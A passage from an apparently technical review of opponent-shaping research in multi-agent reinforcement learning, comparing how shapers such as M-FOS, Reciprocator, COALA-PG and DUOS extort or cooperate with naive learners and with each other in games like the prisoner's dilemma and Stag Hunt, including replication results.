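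- **The learner's specification**: its algorithm, step size and starting policy, whether it resets between lifetimes, and whether it keeps updating during the test.
- **The shaper's specification**: what it can see, which learners it trained against, and how many optimisers and settings the researchers tried.

From the payoffs and the share of rounds ending in each outcome, a reader can calculate both players' average returns, convert them to another scale and compare them with the fixed-policy ceiling. If a study discounts later rounds, the shares need the same weights. Comparing the opponent's return with the figures for naive learners shows whether the shaper harmed it.

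An average across trained shapers can hide large differences between them, so separate figures for each one matter. Three M-FOS agents that Lee and colleagues trained in the same way for the Coin Game scored totals of 114, 105 and 76 against the learner. The "±" figures also measure different kinds of variation in different papers. In the small games, Khan and colleagues give the standard deviation across 20 new learners, while *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* gives a 95% confidence interval across training runs.

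In the Coin Game, each player's pickups of each colour would replace the four outcome shares.

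## How the shaper's objective and training partners affect cooperation

The case for expecting extraction rests on four premises:

1. The shaper maximises only its own return.
2. The learner never retaliates against past exploitation.
3. Some reachable outcome pays the shaper more than mutual cooperation.
4. The shaper can steer the learner to that outcome.

If all four hold, a well-trained shaper will settle on an outcome it prefers to mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the two players the highest possible total, so the learner must then earn less than it would under mutual cooperation.

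Retaliation here means giving up payoff now to punish the shaper for what it did in earlier matches. A naive learner never does this, because it treats the shaper's policy as fixed.

Stag Hunt has no outcome that the shaper prefers to mutual cooperation, and a shaper without memory often can't steer the learner. Researchers have also changed the other two conditions by giving the shaper a different objective or by training it with partners that shape it too.

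### Changing what the shaper maximises

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is the shaper's best outcome. The shaper still maximised only its own return, but doing so now favoured cooperation. It averaged 5.88 and the learner averaged 2.86, which is close to the 3 points the learner gets from mutual cooperation and far above the 0.10 it earned in the ordinary game. The players no longer have the same payoffs, so the gap between their scores is not a sign of exploitation.

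Making the shaper value the learner's payoff, a seemingly more direct remedy, can leave the shaper open to exploitation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the sum is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating therefore raises the shaper's reward by 2 whatever the learner does, while the learner still gains 1 by defecting. In a single round, the equilibrium shifts to the shaper cooperating and the learner defecting, which gives the shaper 0 and the learner 4 in the original payoffs.

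A shaper that maximises the sum of both players' scores would still do better if the learner cooperated too, but it can't bring this about by making small changes to a policy of unconditional cooperation. In this game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 3, so the learner benefits from cooperating only if this raises the shaper's probability of cooperating in the next round by more than a third. A shaper that always cooperates would therefore have to start refusing to cooperate more than a third of the time after the learner defects. If it refuses less often, the learner has no reason to change, and each refusal lowers the sum by 2.

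Zhou, Hong and Kao's Reciprocator adds a reward for reciprocating the other player's influence on the agent's returns. Lee and colleagues paired it with the naive learner in three of the small games. The table compares it with M-FOS, which maximises only its own return. The naive learner's score is second in each pair.

| Game | Reciprocator, learner | M-FOS, learner | Each earns if both cooperate |
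|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.08, 1.93 | 3.88, 1.08 | 3 |
| Chicken | 2.69, 2.08 | 3.91, 0.98 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.92, 2.26 | 3.93, 3.94 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner earned more than Reciprocator. The two averages imply that both players defected in 66% to 71% of rounds, and that the learner defected alone in 17 more rounds per hundred than Reciprocator did. All eight of Reciprocator's opponents in this game earned more than it did. In chicken, Reciprocator earned more than the learner but less than it would have if both had swerved, so this was not extraction.

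A less selfish objective does not guarantee a better result for the learner. The clearest example is Stag Hunt, where the learner earned 1.68 fewer points per round with Reciprocator than with M-FOS.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because Reciprocator learns from scratch in each 50-match lifetime, while M-FOS has already trained on millions of lifetimes. Slow learning may explain some of Reciprocator's low scores. Reciprocator did better with a copy of itself. In prisoner's dilemma self-play, it scored 0.62 and the naive learner scored 0.03, on a scale where 0 is the worst self-play score and 1 is DUOS's.

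### M-FOS: from naive learners to self-play

Lu and colleagues kept the selfish objective and changed the training partners. They expected M-FOS agents trained only against each other to be unstable and to depend heavily on their starting points, so they introduced self-play gradually. An agent trains against a naive learner with probability λ and against another M-FOS agent otherwise. λ starts at 1 and decreases to 0 over training.

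M-FOS draws on the tracing procedure, a method in game theory for choosing among several equilibria. In that procedure, the players start with a shared expectation of how a rational player would behave, then repeatedly adjust their policies to each other. M-FOS starts from a good reply to a naive learner.

In the released code for the prisoner's dilemma, λ falls by 0.0015 per update and reaches 0 after 667 of the 1,024 updates. About two thirds of all updates are therefore self-play. The two agents start from different random networks, and each trains on its own reward.

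Two M-FOS agents trained this way averaged −1.01 each, almost exactly the payoff from mutual cooperation, and their final policies were mostly close to tit-for-tat. When Lee and colleagues reran the procedure with mutual cooperation worth 3, the agents averaged 2.99.

M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners, without self-play, scored 0.005 on the normalised scale when playing copies of themselves, compared with 1.028 for agents trained with the gradual schedule. Against the history-based version of M-FOS, which had also trained only on naive learners, M-FOS earned 1.05 and its opponent 1.04, both just above the mutual-defection payoff. A selfish objective can therefore lead to cooperation or near-constant defection, depending on the training partners.

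A shaper can learn to exploit another shaper. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, for example, it learned to exploit LOLA. LOLA uses the same update rule in every lifetime, even if that rule led to bad results in earlier ones. An M-FOS partner changes its meta-policy between lifetimes, so it can learn to stop rewarding an exploiter. This gives the exploiter a reason to cooperate that neither LOLA nor a naive learner provides.

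These results do not show that an M-FOS agent trained in self-play would treat a naive learner better. M-FOS's score of −0.51 against the naive learner comes from agents trained specifically against that learner. The self-play agents spend the last third of their training without naive learners and may lose some of their ability to exploit them.

The procedure is also less reliable in the Coin Game. Lu and colleagues reported a score of 20.56 for each of two M-FOS agents. Lee and colleagues reran the original code with three seeds and got scores of 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42. Only the last was above their threshold of 15.4. In their own version of the game, two runs produced scores above 25 and the third produced −3.48.

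### Why agents that extort can learn to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues explain why early practice against naive learners helps shapers cooperate. A shaper first learns to extort the naive learners. When it later meets another shaper with the same kind of policy, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more.

The extortion policy from the earlier worked example shows how this can happen. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, an agent using it cooperates with probability 0.8 after both players cooperated, 0.3 after only the agent did, 0.5 after only its opponent did and 0 after neither did. In the long run, the agent earns three times as much as its opponent. If two agents use this policy against each other, each must earn three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both earn zero.

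Now suppose the first agent adds a small amount e to all four of its probabilities, and the second adds f to all of its own. As long as no probability exceeds 1, the first agent's long-run average payoff is

1.25e + 3.75f.

The first agent gains by raising e even if the second never changes f, and the second gains by raising f even if the first never changes e. If both continue until e and f reach 0.2, their probabilities are 1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2. They then cooperate permanently and earn 1 each, although each considered only its own payoff.

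This example considers only one way the policies can change. Each agent also gains by forgiving the other's defections, because that too makes it cooperate more often. But if it forgives too readily, the other player no longer has a reason to cooperate. In the example, this happens once the other player's cooperation raises the agent's probability of cooperating by less than 0.35, assuming the agent's response to its own last move stays the same. Continued training against naive learners counteracts this excessive forgiveness, because an agent that forgives everything can't teach a naive learner to cooperate.

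### Mixed groups with exact gradients

Meulemans and colleagues tested the explanation with the same kind of memory-one shapers that had extorted naive learners. These shapers keep one policy throughout a lifetime, so when two of them played each other, both followed the ordinary gradient.

Two shapers that had first trained against naive learners began with extortion policies, but these became cooperative once the shapers trained only against each other. Shapers also learned to cooperate with each other when they trained with a mix of naive learners and shapers from the start. Shapers that trained only with other shapers from the start kept defecting against each other. No shaper in such a group observes another player learning, so its gradient contains no information about how rewarding a partner's cooperation could change that partner's later policy.

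Naive learners give shapers a way out of mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues calculated that a shaper that always defects can gain by sometimes rewarding a partner that has cooperated, whether it trains against naive learners alone or in a mixed group.

In a later experiment, shapers started with a 1% probability of cooperating in every situation. They quickly learned to influence naive learners, but took longer to start cooperating in the first round of a match. Once they did, they soon cooperated fully with each other.

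Tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium in the mixed group either. Shapers that started with it moved to a policy that taught naive learners to cooperate faster, but they still cooperated fully with other shapers.

Training with other shapers also limits how much an agent with a memory-one policy can exploit a naive learner. If two such agents cooperate with each other in every round, their policies must always cooperate after mutual cooperation. If one of them meets a naive learner that has learned to cooperate every time, the two will also settle into mutual cooperation. The agent can exploit the learner before then, but to continue afterwards it needs a longer memory or some other way to tell its partners apart.

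The same account explains why two LOLA agents that looked many naive updates ahead earned little together. Each tried to extort the other. Adding the ordinary gradient against the other agent's current policy improved their results.

### Mixed groups that learn from play

Meulemans and colleagues also used sampled play instead of exact values to train recurrent networks whose memory spans an entire lifetime of 20 matches, each 10 rounds long. The naive learner updated on 16 parallel matches at a time. In the mixed group, each of four shapers met a naive learner 75% of the time and another shaper otherwise. The shapers received no label identifying their opponent.

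Because the naive learner averages over 16 matches, any single move by the shaper has only a small effect on its next update. Their method, COALA-PG, corrects for this when it gives credit for a move. For a batch of B parallel matches, the credit is

(1/B) × the remaining return in the current match + the average later return across the batch.

The M-FOS rule leaves out the factor 1/B, so with 16 matches it gives the current match 16 times as much weight relative to later ones. This makes the immediate gains from defection look more important than defection's effect on the learner. The original M-FOS experiments in the prisoner's dilemma used exact values and did not have this problem.

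In the mixed group, shapers trained with COALA-PG learned to cooperate with each other, while those trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting. When the naive learners were removed, COALA-PG shapers also failed to learn to cooperate. In a separate experiment with only naive learners as opponents, COALA-PG learned to extort them. It kept defection low early in the lifetime, then exploited the learner towards the end. Because the two results come from different training runs, they do not establish how the shapers from the mixed group treat a naive learner.

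Meulemans and colleagues found a similar pattern in CleanUp-lite, a small grid game in which two players collect apples beside a river. Apples grow faster when the river is clean, but cleaning it earns no points directly. A player can also freeze the other for five steps. Shapers trained only with naive learners got those learners to do more of the cleaning. Shapers trained in a mixed group froze each other less often and shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with other methods.

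The one attempt by another team to reproduce the mixed-group result failed. COALA-PG has no released code. Lee and colleagues' version scored 1.376 and 1.401 with naive learners, well above the threshold of 0.40, but only 0.035 on the recovery measure for mixed groups, where the threshold was 0.5. A further run, with the published number of optimisation steps, also failed.

The failure could be due to a missing implementation detail, or the result may depend on narrow settings. It weakens the evidence that mixed training reliably produces cooperation when agents have to learn from play, but it does not affect the experiments with exact gradients or the calculation showing that naive learners make constant defection unstable.

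### Agents that learn within a match

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the division between fast learners and slow shapers. Their agents are recurrent networks that play single matches of 100 rounds, half against another learning agent and half against a memory-one policy with randomly chosen probabilities. The agent has to work out from its opponent's moves what it is facing.

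The best reply differs from one random policy to another, so the agents learn to adapt within a match. An opponent can steer this adaptation, which makes the agents vulnerable in the same way as a naive learner. Training also changes the network's weights between matches, and through these changes an agent can learn to shape how others adapt.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard policy-gradient method. In the other, called predictive policy improvement, a network learns to predict the moves and rewards in a match. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the value Q of each action. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

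p(action) × exp(βQ),

where p is the network's own prediction and β sets how strongly the estimated value counts. The network then trains on the resulting matches, and the process repeats.

Both methods led to cooperation between learning agents. Cooperation collapsed when Weis and colleagues removed the random policies, and also when they kept those policies but told the agents at the start of each match what they were facing. The second test is more informative because the opponents stayed the same. In the predictive method, removing the random policies also changed the pretraining data, so the first test does not isolate the effect of the partners. An agent that knows it is facing another learner doesn't need to infer how that opponent behaves, so it may not develop the adaptability that makes mutual shaping possible.

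To examine the mechanism, Weis and colleagues trained an agent only on random policies and froze its weights, though it could still adapt within a match. They then trained new agents against it. An agent trained with the predictive method earned about 0.9 a round, and one trained with A2C earned about 1.25. They describe the predictive agent's result as extortion, but mutual cooperation yields 1 a round, so only the A2C agent earned enough for its result to count as extraction.

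When two of these exploiters trained against each other, they initially became more cooperative under both methods. Some A2C pairs later returned to mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. There were no random policies at this stage, so the agents may also have lost the conditional behaviour that had supported cooperation. The A2C agents in the full mixed group reached cooperation, but they used a different learning rate and a stronger incentive to explore, so the comparison does not establish why some pairs returned to defection.

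This is further evidence that selfish agents can learn to cooperate if they train with suitable partners. Random fixed policies were enough, so the partners do not have to include naive gradient learners. The agents still defected heavily against fixed policies that did not reciprocate, so they had not become generally cooperative. Three of the paper's authors also worked on the earlier mixed-group study, so an independent replication is still missing.

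### DUOS and the shared return

DUOS exploits naive learners but cooperates with copies of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over their lifetime and in 99.8% of rounds at the end of it. DUOS agents trained from different seeds also cooperated with each other, so they did not need an identical partner. The agents are not told who they are facing, so the update rule must respond to differences in how the opponent plays.

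In the later rounds of training against exploiters, the share of self-play fell from 40% to 30%, and the share of naive learners fell from 40% to 25%. This mixture resembles the mixed groups of Meulemans and colleagues, but the objectives differ. DUOS trains on its own return against other opponents, and in self-play it gives both copies credit for the average of their returns.

This removes the incentive to exploit a copy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies average 2.5 in a round where one exploits the other, and 3 in a round where both cooperate. DUOS's cooperation with copies is therefore not good evidence that agents maximising only their own returns would learn to cooperate.

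Lee and colleagues defend the shared credit when discussing a variant trained only in self-play. Both copies use the same rule in a symmetric game, so they have the same expected return. The average of their returns therefore gives an unbiased estimate of how a change to the shared rule affects one copy's return.

The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that both players change together. Suppose two copies play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and each cooperates with probability p. If one player raises p while the other stays the same, its expected payoff changes at a rate of −1 − p, so it should defect. If both raise p together, each player's expected payoff changes at a rate of 3 − 2p, which is always positive. Players that share a rule would therefore learn to cooperate, even though either player alone would gain by defecting.

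The variant trained only in self-play supports this objection, because it reached full cooperation by the ninth or tenth match of a lifetime without any naive learners. The shapers of Meulemans and colleagues, which trained on their own returns, stayed in mutual defection when they had only each other as partners. The two experiments differ in other ways, but shared credit is a likely reason the results differ.

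M-FOS gives better evidence on this point because its two self-play agents each maximise their own reward. A direct test for DUOS would train two separate rules together, keep the naive learners in the mixture, and credit each rule only with its own return. If the rules still learned to cooperate, the shared credit would not be necessary for cooperation.
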